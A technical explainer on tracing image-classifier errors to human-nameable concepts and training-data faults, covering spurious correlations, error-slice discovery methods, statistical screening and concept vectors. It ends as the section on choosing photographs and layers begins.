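# Explaining image-classifier errors by testing concepts and tracing them to the training data

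## Classifier errors, concepts and gaps in training data

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a photograph one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it by showing it many correctly labeled photographs and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. Suppose the list is cat, dog, bear, bird and elephant, and every dog in the training photographs stood in snow. The classifier might then label a dog on a kitchen floor "cat" because the photograph has no snow.

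Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022), in *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, deliberately built a classifier of this kind. They trained it on 750 images of those five animals, using only pictures of dogs that also contained snow. When they tested it on new photographs, it recognised 76% of 50 dogs with snow and 12% of 50 dogs without.

An engineer who meets such an error in a classifier she did not build has to work out its cause. The training set may have held too few images of this sort, the preprocessing (the resizing and colour adjustment that come before the network) may have distorted the picture, or the network may have learned a cue that merely tends to accompany dogs. Each cause needs a different repair. Abid and colleagues imagine a pathologist whose downloaded model fails because the hues of his slides differ from those in the training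 data; he can correct the hues without changing the model. A dermatologist whose patients differ in skin colour from the training patients has to collect more images. In the slides for their talk, Abid and colleagues say that choosing between such diagnoses is often an ad hoc process. Their example is a zebra to which a classifier gave a 78% probability of being an African crocodile, and that figure does not help an engineer decide which cause to investigate.

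### From pixels to a label

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as about 150,000 numbers. Each layer of the network computes a new list of numbers from the previous one, and that list is the image's **embedding** at that layer. Abid and colleagues mostly used the second-to-last layer of a network called ResNet-18, where the embedding has 512 numbers. They divide the network into two parts at that layer. The bottom part b turns an image x into its embedding b(x), and the top part t turns the embedding into a score for each class, so the whole classifier is t(b(x)). The top part can use only the information about the kitchen dog that is in those 512 numbers.

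In the simplest case, the top part multiplies each number of the embedding by a weight and adds up the results, using a different set of weights for each class. The sum for a class is its **logit**, a raw score that can take any value. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so the probability of class k is exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j), where z_k is the logit of class k and the sum runs over all classes. With two classes and logits of 1 for dog and 3 for cat, the probabilities are 0.12 and 0.88. If something in the picture added 2 to the dog logit, the two probabilities would be equal.

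Training uses these probabilities to compute a penalty for each image, usually −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. The penalty is 0.13 when p is 0.88 and 2.1 when p is 0.12. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the average penalty. Because the penalty depends only on the probability given to the correct label, any feature that separates the labels in the training images can lower it, whether or not that feature is part of the animal, such as ears or fur. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which most training cows stand on grass. Detecting grass is then a successful strategy, but the resulting network fails on a cow at the beach. A network can also make the opposite mistake and label a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep.

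### Concepts and faults of the training set

A **concept** is a property of an image that people can name and recognise, such as snow or grass. This is close to the most common usage in the field, which *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) gives as a notion that natural language can describe. The 170 concepts that Abid and colleagues drew up include objects such as a mirror or a person, settings such as a street, textures such as stripes, and qualities of the whole picture such as blurriness or greenness.

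To see how a concept gets tied to a label, take a training set with only two classes. The counts are invented.

| Invented training set | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cat | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Total | 950 | 1,050 | 2,000 |

A concept and a label are correlated when P(label given concept) differs from P(label). *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a study of text classifiers, starts from the same condition. In the 2,000 dog and cat images, P(dog) is 0.5, but P(dog given snow) is 900/950, or about 0.95, and P(dog given no snow) is 100/1,050, or about 0.10. The rule "dog if there is snow, otherwise cat" labels 1,850 of the images correctly, or 92.5%, without any information about the animal. A network that output these two conditional frequencies would have an average penalty of 0.26, against 0.69 for one that always answered fifty-fifty. An ordinary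 test set would not expose the snow rule, because engineers usually make the test set by holding back a random part of the same collection, and the rule scores about 92.5% there as well. Geirhos and colleagues stress that, on test images drawn like the training images, nobody can tell a rule about the background from the rule that the designers wanted.

The inequality holds for floppy ears as well as for snow, so it cannot define a fault by itself. A **spurious correlation** is an association between a concept and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what makes the label correct. Deciding what makes a label correct requires a judgement about the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, illustrates this with photographs of landbirds and waterbirds. The water behind a bird is irrelevant if the task is to sort birds by their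 own characteristics, but relevant if the task is to sort them by habitat. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also leave the final judgement to domain experts. The literature has not settled on one formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. Many papers call a spurious correlation a "shortcut" when the model uses it.

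The source of the correlation affects what can be done about it. The survey separates correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by data collection. Waterbirds do spend more time on water, so that correlation would remain even in a perfectly representative sample. If a photographer's signature appears only on the waterbird pictures because of who supplied them, such a sample would remove that correlation.

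Training data can also have **coverage gaps**, which are concepts, or combinations of concept and class, that are rare or absent. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) formally define such gaps separately from spurious correlations. They distinguish attributes that are much rarer than others in training from attributes that have zero probability in training but appear in use. Abid and colleagues found both kinds of gap in medical images. A classifier for collapsed lungs had seen only frontal chest X-rays in training and then received images taken from the side. A collection of skin photographs had 259 training images of allergic contact dermatitis for the lightest skin tones, 137 for intermediate ones and 24 for dark ones.

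In the invented table, the correlation and the gap overlap, because having only 100 dogs without snow is part of what makes snow informative. A gap can also occur without a correlation. If 950 of the 1,000 dogs and 950 of the 1,000 cats were shown with snow, P(dog given snow) would be exactly 0.5, so snow would not help to tell dogs from cats, but the network would still have trained on few animals without snow.

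The engineer first sees errors and, with luck, notices that they cluster. An **error slice** is a group of images that share a describable property and on which the model errs much more often than elsewhere. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) requires accuracy inside the slice to be lower than accuracy outside it by more than a set margin, which was ten points for trained models. One example is chest X-ray models that learned to recognise a collapsed lung by the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat it. These models miss patients who have no drain yet, for whom a missed diagnosis could be fatal. *Domino* traces slices to three kinds of deficiency in the training data: a rare subgroup, a correlation, or a subgroup with many wrong labels. Finding that a classifier fails on photos of dogs without snow does not yet tell the engineer which of these deficiencies is responsible.

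### Three claims in one explanation

"It got the dog wrong because the training dogs were all in snow" sounds like a single claim. It contains three, and each can be true while the next is false:

- the training data contain a correlation between snow and the label "dog";
- the model relies on snow, meaning that its output changes when the snow changes and all else stays the same;
- that reliance produced this particular error.

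Evidence for the correlation comes from counting training images annotated for whether they show snow, which doesn't require running the classifier. But a network may not use the correlation. Ravuru and Srivastava trained two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on the same sentence pairs, then edited sentences to remove a suspicious cue while keeping the meaning. Of ten cues that the statistics had flagged, nine passed their test for influence on BERT's predictions and six passed for RoBERTa's. Counting could not have revealed this difference, because both models had the same training data. No cue passed the test in sentiment classification.

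Images show a similar but less clear pattern. Abid and colleagues trained twenty animal classifiers, each with one class tied to one concept in the training data. In one, every training elephant appeared with a building, just as every training dog had appeared with snow. Elephant accuracy was 82% with a building and 72% without. With 50 images of each kind, that is a difference of five elephants, which could be due to chance. Dog accuracy fell by 64 percentage points, although the correlation was equally complete.

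Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) partly explain this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by distinguishing a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily the network can extract it). In one experiment, each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of either shape helped predict the class. When they made the circle larger, ResNet-18 relied on the circle's colour even where the square's colour was more predictive. Snow may be highly available for the same reason, since it often fills more of a photograph than the dog does. The 0.95 in the invented table measures snow's predictivity, not how much the network relies on it.

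Showing that a classifier relies on a concept requires changing the concept, holding the rest of the image fixed and comparing the outputs. Adebayo and colleagues score reliance this way. They start with images that lack the suspect signal, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and that the model assigns to other classes. They then add the tag and record the share that the model now assigns to the class that carried tags in training. They count models scoring above 0.85 as relying on the signal and models scoring below 0.1 as not relying on it. Comparing accuracy on two groups of photographs, as in the 76% and 12% for dogs, is weaker evidence. Dogs photographed without snow are more often indoors, and perhaps closer to the camera or half behind a chair, any of which could also lower accuracy. A checklist in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development* (2025) accordingly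 includes both an audit of associations in the data and controlled perturbation of the suspected factors.

Even when a classifier is proven to rely on a concept, that concept may not explain a particular error. The kitchen photograph, for example, might also be blurred. The snow classifier failed on 24% of the dogs that did have snow, and missing snow cannot explain those errors. Suppose that the classifier would have failed at the same rate on the snowless dogs if snow were added, and that adding snow never turns a correct answer into an error. Then about 24 of every 88 errors on snowless dogs would have happened anyway, so blaming the missing snow would be wrong for roughly one error in four, even in a model built to depend on snow. This estimate is rough because the two groups of photographs differ in other ways, but it fits Abid and colleagues' observation that images of one class are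 misclassified for different reasons.

Evidence about one error therefore has to come from that image, by finding out whether the classifier would have predicted "dog" if there had been snow and nothing else had changed. A conceptual counterfactual is the smallest change in a few concepts that would correct the prediction. It estimates the effect of adding snow in the embedding, while editing the photograph tests it more directly. To show that the training data also caused the error, the engineer has to change the data, retrain the classifier and see whether the error goes away.

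### Why a heat map cannot name the concept

Many engineers would first try a heat map, a coloured overlay that estimates how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) calls heat maps the most prevalent explanation of their type. They can work well for snow, which occupies a definite part of the picture. The best-known demonstration is in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), where a classifier trained on 20 hand-picked photographs labelled an animal a wolf whenever there was snow, or a light patch, at the bottom of the picture. A display of the influential regions highlighted the background.

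A heat map can highlight a region without showing which of its properties mattered. A patch of skin has a colour, a texture, some degree of sharpness and possibly hair, and the map looks the same whichever of these changed the logit. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) describes the same problem with bird species. The maps highlight the head or upper body of nearly every bird but don't show whether colour or shape mattered. Blur over the whole picture isn't confined to any region. When Abid and colleagues applied Grad-CAM++, a common heat-map method, to misclassified images of dermatitis on dark skin, it did not reveal skin tone as the reason. Adebayo and colleagues found heat maps less effective for a blurred background than for a visible tag, and found that the maps could also highlight a signal in models that did not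 rely on it.

### The order of the work

The engineer first screens the errors statistically for concepts that accompany them. For each candidate, she finds a concept vector, a direction in the embedding along which the concept grows stronger, and checks whether small steps along it change the classifier's output for the class. Next, she computes a conceptual counterfactual for the misclassified image and alters the concept in real photographs to see whether the prediction changes too. She turns to the training set only after these tests, to count examples of the concept, repair the data and retrain the classifier.

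Counting comes so late because people who download a trained classifier often have no access to its training images. The steps inside the embedding need only the network and some example pictures for each concept. Abid and colleagues generally used 100 pictures with the concept and 100 without. An engineer who has the training set, with every image already labeled for the presence of snow, can count first.

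## Finding concepts that go with the errors

An engineer looking at 50 misclassified photos of dogs can think of dozens of things they have in common. Most of these will also be true of the dog photos the classifier got right, so she needs to compare the two groups. She wants a short list of statements that she could disprove with more images, such as "this classifier errs more often on dogs photographed without snow".

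The simplest way to screen a concept is to compare, within one class, the error rate on images that contain it with the error rate on images that don't. For example, if a classifier mislabels 5 of 100 dog images with snow and 45 of 100 without it (these numbers are invented), its errors on dogs are associated with missing snow. The comparison is limited to one class because classes differ in difficulty. If cats were harder to classify than dogs and seldom appeared in snow, combining the two classes would link errors to missing snow even if snow had no effect on the error rate for either animal.

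To judge whether chance could have produced the gap, she first assumes that snow makes no difference. The best estimate of the common error rate is then 50/200, or 0.25, and the standard error of the difference between two groups of 100 is √(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/100 + 1/100)), about 0.061. Dividing the observed difference of 0.40 by this gives z ≈ 6.5. If snow made no difference, z would fall outside ±1.96 in about one in 20 samples, and outside ±6.5 in fewer than one in a billion.

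Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021), in *What do You Mean?*, run a similar screen on concepts that people name. They compute heat maps for a sample of images, ask annotators to describe the highlighted areas, and record which words apply to which image. A chi-square test (for a two-by-two table, the square of z) then compares each word with the label that the classifier predicted. They keep words with a p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no effect) below 0.05. They rank these by Cramér's V, a measure of strength from 0 to 1 that does not grow just because the sample is larger. For snow and errors, V is 6.5/√200, or 0.46. When Balayn and colleagues stamped dates and city names on photographs of pedestrians, words for the stamped text ranked highest, and the few irrelevant concepts had a V below 0.2.

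### The cost of screening many concepts

Most engineers would test other concepts besides snow. Suppose an engineer screens 168 concepts, about as many as Abid and colleagues drew up, and none of them has any effect. At a threshold of 0.05, about 8 will appear significant by chance (168 × 0.05 = 8.4). The strongest will typically have a z near 2.9 and a p-value near 0.004, which would look convincing to someone who didn't know about the other 167 tests. Testing pairs of concepts would produce many more false findings, since 168 concepts form 14,028 pairs and 5% of those is about 700.

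The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/168, or about 0.0003. This keeps the chance of even one false finding to at most 5%. Snow passes easily, but a weaker effect may not. If the classifier got 14 of 100 dogs on carpet wrong and 5 of 100 dogs not on carpet, z would be about 2.2 and the p-value 0.03, so the correction would discard the carpet effect even though it could be real.

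The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with k × 0.05/168, and keeps everything up to the last one that falls below its limit. If the ten smallest p-values are all below 0.0029, for example, she keeps all ten. This limits the expected share of false findings on the list to 5%, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of having any. Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for a list that she will test again anyway.

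### A third concept behind the association

Neither correction helps when the association is real but snow has nothing to do with it. Dogs in snow are usually outdoors in daylight, whereas many dogs without snow are in dim rooms. Here are the same 200 dogs again, sorted by light:

| Invented test images | With snow | Without snow |
|---|---|---|
| Bright light | 0 errors in 90 | 0 errors in 10 |
| Dim light | 5 errors in 10 | 45 errors in 90 |
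| All dogs | 5 errors in 100 | 45 errors in 100 |

The bottom row gave z ≈ 6.5. In dim light, however, the classifier gets half the dogs wrong with or without snow, and in bright light it gets none wrong. Sorting the images by a third concept and comparing only within each group is called stratifying. To combine the groups into one test, the engineer works out how many errors the snowless dogs would have if snow made no difference. In dim light there are 50 errors among 100 dogs, and 90 of the dogs are snowless, so she expects 45 errors among those 90, which is what she observes. She should now suspect the light, and collecting photographs of dogs on bright beaches would have wasted money.

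Stratifying has limits. Two of the table's cells hold only ten dogs each, and 5 errors in 10 is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. If every snowless dog had been in dim light, she could not have made the comparison. She can also stratify only by concepts that someone has thought of and marked in the images.

Balayn and colleagues found a stray association of this kind in their pedestrian photographs. They had planted only text, but the word "coat" passed the chi-square test with a V of 0.19. They explain that the coat always appeared next to the text and was in 13% of the images of women and 2% of the images of men. If a heat map extends past the edge of a date stamp, it will also include whatever is behind the stamp.

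### People as a source of concepts

The calculation is quick once someone has named the concepts and marked the images. One way to name them is to give a person better tools for examining the images. *ESCAPE* (Ahn, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive program in which the user picks two classes that the classifier confuses and views correctly and incorrectly classified images side by side. The user then selects image fragments that share a property, and the program averages their embeddings into a concept vector. It plots how strongly each concept is associated with one class over the other in the training data and how much it influences the errors. Ahn and colleagues look for "misleading" associations, which are spurious correlations, such as grass with dogs, and "missing" ones, which are patterns that could occur in a class but that the model never learned, such as black cats.

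Ahn and colleagues tested the program on 22 people with experience in machine learning or statistics, half of whom had only a table of errors and a list of images. The cat and dog classifier had five planted correlations. Eight of the 11 people with the full program found that cages went with cats, compared with two of the 11 without it. Seven with the program found that grass went with dogs, compared with one without it. Hardly anyone in either group found the two weakest correlations, which involved red or pink objects and blue clothing. The concepts that people named had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.39, meaning that most were correct but people missed more than half of those they could have found.

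A concept can also be misnamed even when its association with errors is real. In one of the case studies, an expert confirmed that images with cages were associated with errors, then looked at the images most strongly associated with "cage". They contained tiles, leashes, walls and rugs, all striped or grid-like. The classifier had apparently picked up a pattern of lines, so an engineer who took "cage" literally would have added the wrong images.

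### Hypotheses from captions and reports

Written descriptions of the images offer a much larger vocabulary than any one person would think of. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, search them automatically. Their method needs a joint image-text model such as CLIP, a network that gives an image and a fitting sentence similar embeddings. It works in five steps:

1. A learned function converts each image's embedding in the audited classifier into an embedding in the joint image-text space.
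2. For one class, the method averages the converted embeddings of the correctly classified images and subtracts the average for the misclassified ones. The result should point towards whatever the correct images have and the others lack.
3. It retrieves the sentences that best match this difference. For everyday photographs it takes 200 sentences from automatic captions, and for medical images 100 from radiologists' texts.
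4. A language model, GPT-4o, reads the sentences without seeing any image. It proposes attributes that the classifier may depend on, and writes several test sentences for each.
5. The method scores every image of the class by its similarity to the test sentences. Images below a threshold count as lacking the attribute, and they form an error slice if their error rate exceeds that of the whole class by at least 10%.

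Ghosh and colleagues ran this on six datasets. Three are standard tests with known correlations: Waterbirds (birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds), CelebA (celebrity faces, where few men are blond) and MetaShift (cats mostly indoors, dogs mostly outdoors). The other three are a set of chest X-rays and two sets of mammograms. On X-rays showing a collapsed lung, the classifier was about 98% accurate when a chest tube was present and 31% accurate when there was none. The Waterbirds classifier recognised 97.3% of flying waterbirds but only 68.6% of those not flying, a difference the dataset's designers had not built in.

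These gaps may be overestimated. The sentences come from the direction that separates correctly classified images from misclassified ones, and the last step sorts images by the same converted embeddings. Even if the language model had misnamed the attribute, sorting along roughly that direction would still put many of the errors on one side. A radiologist could settle this by checking whether the low-scoring X-rays really have no tube. Ghosh and colleagues' own search of mammogram records is safer in this respect because the records included each attribute's true values. It found an accuracy gap of 19.5 percentage points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and a gap of 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness in the image file, which nobody would have found by looking at what the pictures show.

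Hospitals often keep a report and technical details for every image. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation*, use both to audit chest X-ray classifiers, and need nothing from the classifier except its predictions. They embed the image, report and technical details with one joint model and concatenate the embeddings. They then group the images with the clustering method from Eyuboglu and colleagues' *Domino*, which favours groups of images that look alike and share a kind of error. To name a group, they compare the words in its reports and technical details with those of correctly classified images from the same class. They score each word by the difference in its average weight between the two sets, where a word weighs more if it is frequent in one text and rare across the collection.

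Liu and colleagues planted all three deficiencies that *Domino* traces slices to, which made the test unusually informative. For each deficiency, they trained a small network 100 times on resampled data. They scored the results by Precision@10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the planted slice. The baseline, which uses no clustering, is the share of planted cases among all the errors.

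| Planted fault | Baseline | Images only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.64 (image and technical details) |
| Too few side views of enlarged hearts | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 (technical details only) |
| Wrong labels on 30% of the abnormal frontal views | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.74 (report and technical details) |

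The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because the technical details include whether an X-ray is a side view. Wrong labels were the hardest fault to find. Only three of the seven combinations of inputs beat the baseline on this fault, and with technical details alone, more than half of the runs produced no valid slice. The word that marked this group was "portable", which has no obvious connection with wrong labels. But in practice it indicates a frontal X-ray, and frontal X-rays were the ones with corrupted labels. An engineer who didn't know this might have blamed portable X-ray machines for the errors.

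### A model that has to name its concepts

Captions and reports come from outside the classifier. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that explanations drawn from an outside language model have no connection to how the audited model reaches its decisions, and may carry over the outside model's biases. For one slice of misclassified women's faces, a captioning method gave the explanation "native" and *Domino* gave "man". They instead audit a **concept bottleneck model**, a network with two parts. The first part, g, estimates the probability that each concept on a fixed list is present, and the second part, f, predicts the label from those estimates alone. Because nothing else reaches f, one can overwrite the estimate for a concept and see exactly how the prediction changes. Training requires images with both concept labels and class labels.

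The first step is to find concepts that matter for the errors. For a misclassified image, let ĉ be the probability that g gives to a concept and ŷ the predicted distribution over classes. The intervention score is

T = (1 − ĉ) · KL(ŷ with the concept set to 0 ‖ ŷ) + ĉ · KL(ŷ with the concept set to 1 ‖ ŷ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. Suppose g gives snow a probability of 0.1 for the kitchen dog, and f answers dog 0.12, cat 0.88. Konforti and colleagues pass f yes-or-no values, so it has already received "no snow", and setting snow to 0 changes nothing. Suppose that setting it to 1 raises dog to 0.80. The divergence is then 0.80 ln(0.80/0.12) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.88), about 1.22, and T is 0.1 × 1.22, or 0.12. For each class the method averages T over the errors and keeps the ten highest concepts.

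T is higher for concepts about which g is uncertain, so a concept that g gets confidently wrong can drop out of the list. If the picture had contained snow and g had given it a probability of 0.001, T would be only 0.0012, although correcting the mistake would change the prediction just as much.

In the second step, the method takes only the misclassified images and converts their concept probabilities into logits, ln(ĉ/(1 − ĉ)). It groups the images with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. Two added penalties favor groups whose images share the same true concept values and the same predicted ones. In the third step, the method overwrites concepts again to find which ones most change an image's membership in its group. These concepts become the keywords, each labeled with whether g predicted it as present or absent and whether that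 prediction was correct.

This last detail helps distinguish between types of fault. In one group of landbirds misclassified as waterbirds, g had wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the images with that concept were waterbirds. This explains the error better than the watery background does, since the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In other groups, g predicted every keyword correctly but f still gave the wrong label, usually when the combination of keywords was rare. For example, blond men without a big nose made up about 1.5% of the men, while blond women without a big nose made up about 22% of the women.

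Konforti and colleagues compared the method with five others on Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and a made-up task of adding two handwritten digits. They trained the bottleneck model in two ways and averaged Precision@10 over the known error slices. On Waterbirds the method scored 0.78 and 0.83, against 0.72 and 0.62 for *Domino*. On CelebA it scored 0.92 and 0.84, against 0.63 and 0.64 for *Domino*. On the digits it scored at least 0.95, and no competitor exceeded 0.50 on the same models. Competitors came close only on MetaShift, where GEORGE, which clusters the embeddings of each class, scored 0.83 against the method's 0.82 in one of the two training settings.

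Part of this lead comes from searching only the errors. Going by the published accuracies, one of the Waterbirds models made about 95 errors, of which 16 were waterbirds on land, so a random group of errors would be about 17% waterbirds on land. *Domino* searches all 3,696 validation images, of which 1.2% are waterbirds on land. Konforti and colleagues think that confining the search to errors is the likely reason for the advantage. The other clustering methods could also be confined to errors, and in one preliminary run, Liu and colleagues more than doubled their precision on wrong labels by clustering only the errors.

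### Grading the match between image and hypothesis

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets a hypothesis be true of an image to a degree, because yes-or-no concepts are a poor fit for statements like "a bicycle partly hidden by a person". The method is mainly for object detectors, which draw a box around every bicycle or car in a picture, so it scores individual boxes as well as whole images.

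A language model first lists hypotheses about which conditions should be hard for the task, such as a bicycle at night. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, then describes a sample of image regions, and the language model turns recurring properties in those descriptions into more hypotheses. The method then asks the vision-language model whether each hypothesis fits each region and takes its logits for "yes" and "no". A softmax over these two logits gives the probability of "yes", which is used as the match score.

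Verification tests whether errors become more frequent as regions match the concept better. The method discards regions with a match score of 0.5 or less, sorts the rest by score and slides a window along them. In each window it fits a straight line of error against match score, and it accepts the hypothesis if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. A slope of 0.2 means the error rate rises by 10 percentage points as the score goes from 0.5 to 1. "Very distant cars" failed because the errors followed no consistent trend. There were too few cars largely hidden by trees to decide whether that hypothesis held.

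Keeping the steepest of many windows is a kind of multiple testing, because a single window can be steep by chance and may hold as few as five regions. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter version that requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 between match score and error, with a p-value below 0.05. They report that it stayed stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It selected hypotheses about as well as the slope did, with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 0.78 against 0.77, so there seems to be little reason to prefer the slope.

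For the main test, Zhang and colleagues collected about 12,000 images of street scenes, everyday objects and faces. Three researchers defined 42 failure patterns, half for detection and half for segmentation (outlining objects exactly), and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On detection, GH-ESD had a Precision@10 of 0.73. HiBug2, which tags every object and searches for combinations of tags with many errors, had 0.63, and versions of two older methods adapted for the task had 0.31 and 0.28. HiBug2 also returned 3,666 slices, compared with 102 for GH-ESD. A language model judged 36% of HiBug2's slices and 74% of GH-ESD's to be related to a real pattern, but the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same model that had proposed GH-ESD's hypotheses. The benchmark is also easier than real use, because Zhang and colleagues replaced every prediction outside the 42 patterns with the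 correct answer, which left no unexplained errors to confuse the search.

### What each method requires

Zhang and colleagues also tested several methods on Waterbirds and CelebA, the two datasets that most of this work has in common.

| Method | What the engineer needs | Precision@10, Waterbirds / CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| LADDER (Ghosh and colleagues) | The classifier's embeddings, captions or reports, a joint image-text model, a language model | 0.86 / 0.85, as measured by Zhang and colleagues |
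| CB-SLICE (Konforti and colleagues) | A concept bottleneck model and concept labels for the images | 0.78–0.83 / 0.84–0.92 |
| GH-ESD (Zhang and colleagues) | The model's errors, a language model, a vision-language model | 1.00 / 1.00 |

The figures in the last column are not comparable enough to rank the methods. Zhang and colleagues give *Domino* 1.00 on Waterbirds, while Konforti and colleagues give it 0.53 on an ordinary network. Konforti and colleagues had reshuffled the validation images to keep the training correlation, which left only 44 waterbirds on land, and choices like that could account for much of the gap. Ghosh and colleagues reported that LADDER beat both *Domino* and a method called FACTS in all their experiments, but in Zhang and colleagues' comparison it did worse than both on these two datasets. Every team found that its own method was the best or close to it.

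The methods' requirements are a better guide to choosing one. An engineer who can see only a model's answers can use GH-ESD or the medical framework. LADDER needs access to the embeddings. CB-SLICE needs the most, since someone must label the concepts and train a bottleneck model. Its explanations also cannot include a concept that is missing from the list of labeled concepts.

That last requirement weakens Konforti and colleagues' objection to outside language models. Their explanations do follow from the audited model's own computation, but that model is a bottleneck model, while the classifier in use is normally an ordinary network. The two err at different rates. On waterbirds over land, the ordinary network was right 75.0% of the time and the bottleneck models 47.7% and 63.6%. On dogs indoors, the figures were 76% against 48% and 42%. An exact account of the bottleneck model's errors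 may therefore be wrong about the errors the engineer set out to explain. Konforti and colleagues point out that one can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network, which makes the two models differ less, but f would still be a new part.

The objection applies more strongly to GH-ESD than to LADDER. LADDER starts from the classifier's own embeddings, though the words come from elsewhere. Ghosh and colleagues list the biases of the pretrained models among its limitations. In GH-ESD, hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those from the images alone. So most of the useful hypotheses would have been much the same for any detector given the same task.

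I would not hold that against it as a source of ideas, since a good suspicion is welcome wherever it comes from.

Letting the outside model also decide which images show the concept is risky, because a wrong word and a wrong marking can then seem to confirm each other. People should mark the images for any hypothesis the engineer plans to act on, and the errors should come from the classifier in use.

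### Exploring and confirming

Balayn and colleagues distinguish between a developer who uses such tools to explore without a precise hypothesis and an auditor who uses them to test one. Exploring and testing require different images. A concept that tops a list of 168 does so partly because of chance variation in the images used to rank it, so a p-value computed on those same images would be too low. On fresh images, a concept with no effect has only the usual 1 in 20 chance of passing at 0.05.

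Before looking at the fresh images, the engineer writes down the concept, the class, the expected direction of the effect, the third concepts by which she will stratify, and the threshold. If she is testing five hypotheses, the threshold for each is 0.05/5 = 0.01. Whoever marks the images for snow should not know which ones the classifier got wrong, because they may be tempted to see a little snow in the background of an image they know it got right.

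She needs more images to detect a smaller effect. If the true error rates are 5% and 45%, about 20 dogs of each kind give her an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. For the carpet effect, where the rates are 5% and 14%, she needs about 165 of each for the same chance. The easiest way to get these images is to set aside half of the existing test images before exploring, but this leaves too few for rare groups. Half of the 44 waterbirds on land is only 22, so an engineer with a suspicion about those birds would have to find more images.

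## Measuring a concept inside the classifier

Suppose fresh images confirm that the classifier misclassifies dogs more often when there is no snow. So far, people have judged which photographs show snow, but nobody has examined how the network represents it. To test whether the classifier relies on snow, the engineer needs a quantity inside the network that increases with the amount of snow in a picture. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed deriving this quantity from example photographs, and many later methods build on theirs.

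### Making the vector

The engineer chooses a layer and collects two sets of photographs, one with snow and one without. She runs them all through the network as far as that layer and records each embedding b(x). Then she trains a linear classifier, which researchers call a probe, to tell the two sets of embeddings apart. The network's own weights stay as they were. The probe gives each image the score

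v · b(x) + c,

where v is a list of weights as long as the embedding and c is a constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. In logistic regression, a common kind of probe, the probability of snow is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and training adjusts v and c to lower the same −ln p penalty that trained the network.

The points with a score of zero form the probe's boundary, which is a straight line if the embedding has two numbers and a flat surface in more dimensions if it has 512. The normal to the boundary, which is the direction of v, stands at right angles to it and points towards the snow side. This direction is the concept vector. The signed distance of an image from the boundary is

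d(x) = (v · b(x) + c) / ‖v‖,

where ‖v‖ is the length of v, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. It is positive on the snow side and negative on the other.

For example, suppose an embedding has two numbers and the probe has v = (3, 4) and c = −10, so ‖v‖ = 5. A dog in a snowy field has the embedding (4, 2). Its score is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, so it lies 10/5 = 2 units inside the snow side. The kitchen dog, at (1, 1), has a score of −3 and a distance of −3/5 = −0.6. Moving it 0.6 units in the direction of v, which is (0.6, 0.8), takes it to (1.36, 1.48), on the boundary.

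Finally, the engineer measures the probe's accuracy on photographs it was not trained on. Accuracy on the training photographs means little, because an embedding usually has far more numbers than she has photographs. For *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 objects, each on 50 images with the object and 50 without. Every probe separated its training images perfectly, but the average accuracy on new images was 81%. Kim and colleagues warn that even a random set of images, with no concept in common, will produce a vector.

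If held-out accuracy is near 50%, the layer may contain no information about snow, or may encode it in a way that no flat boundary can separate. But small test sets give imprecise estimates of accuracy. Kim and colleagues held out a third as many images as they trained on. With 30 photographs of each kind, that split leaves 15 of the 60 for testing, and 12 correct out of 15 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 52% to 96%.

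### Which photographs and which layer

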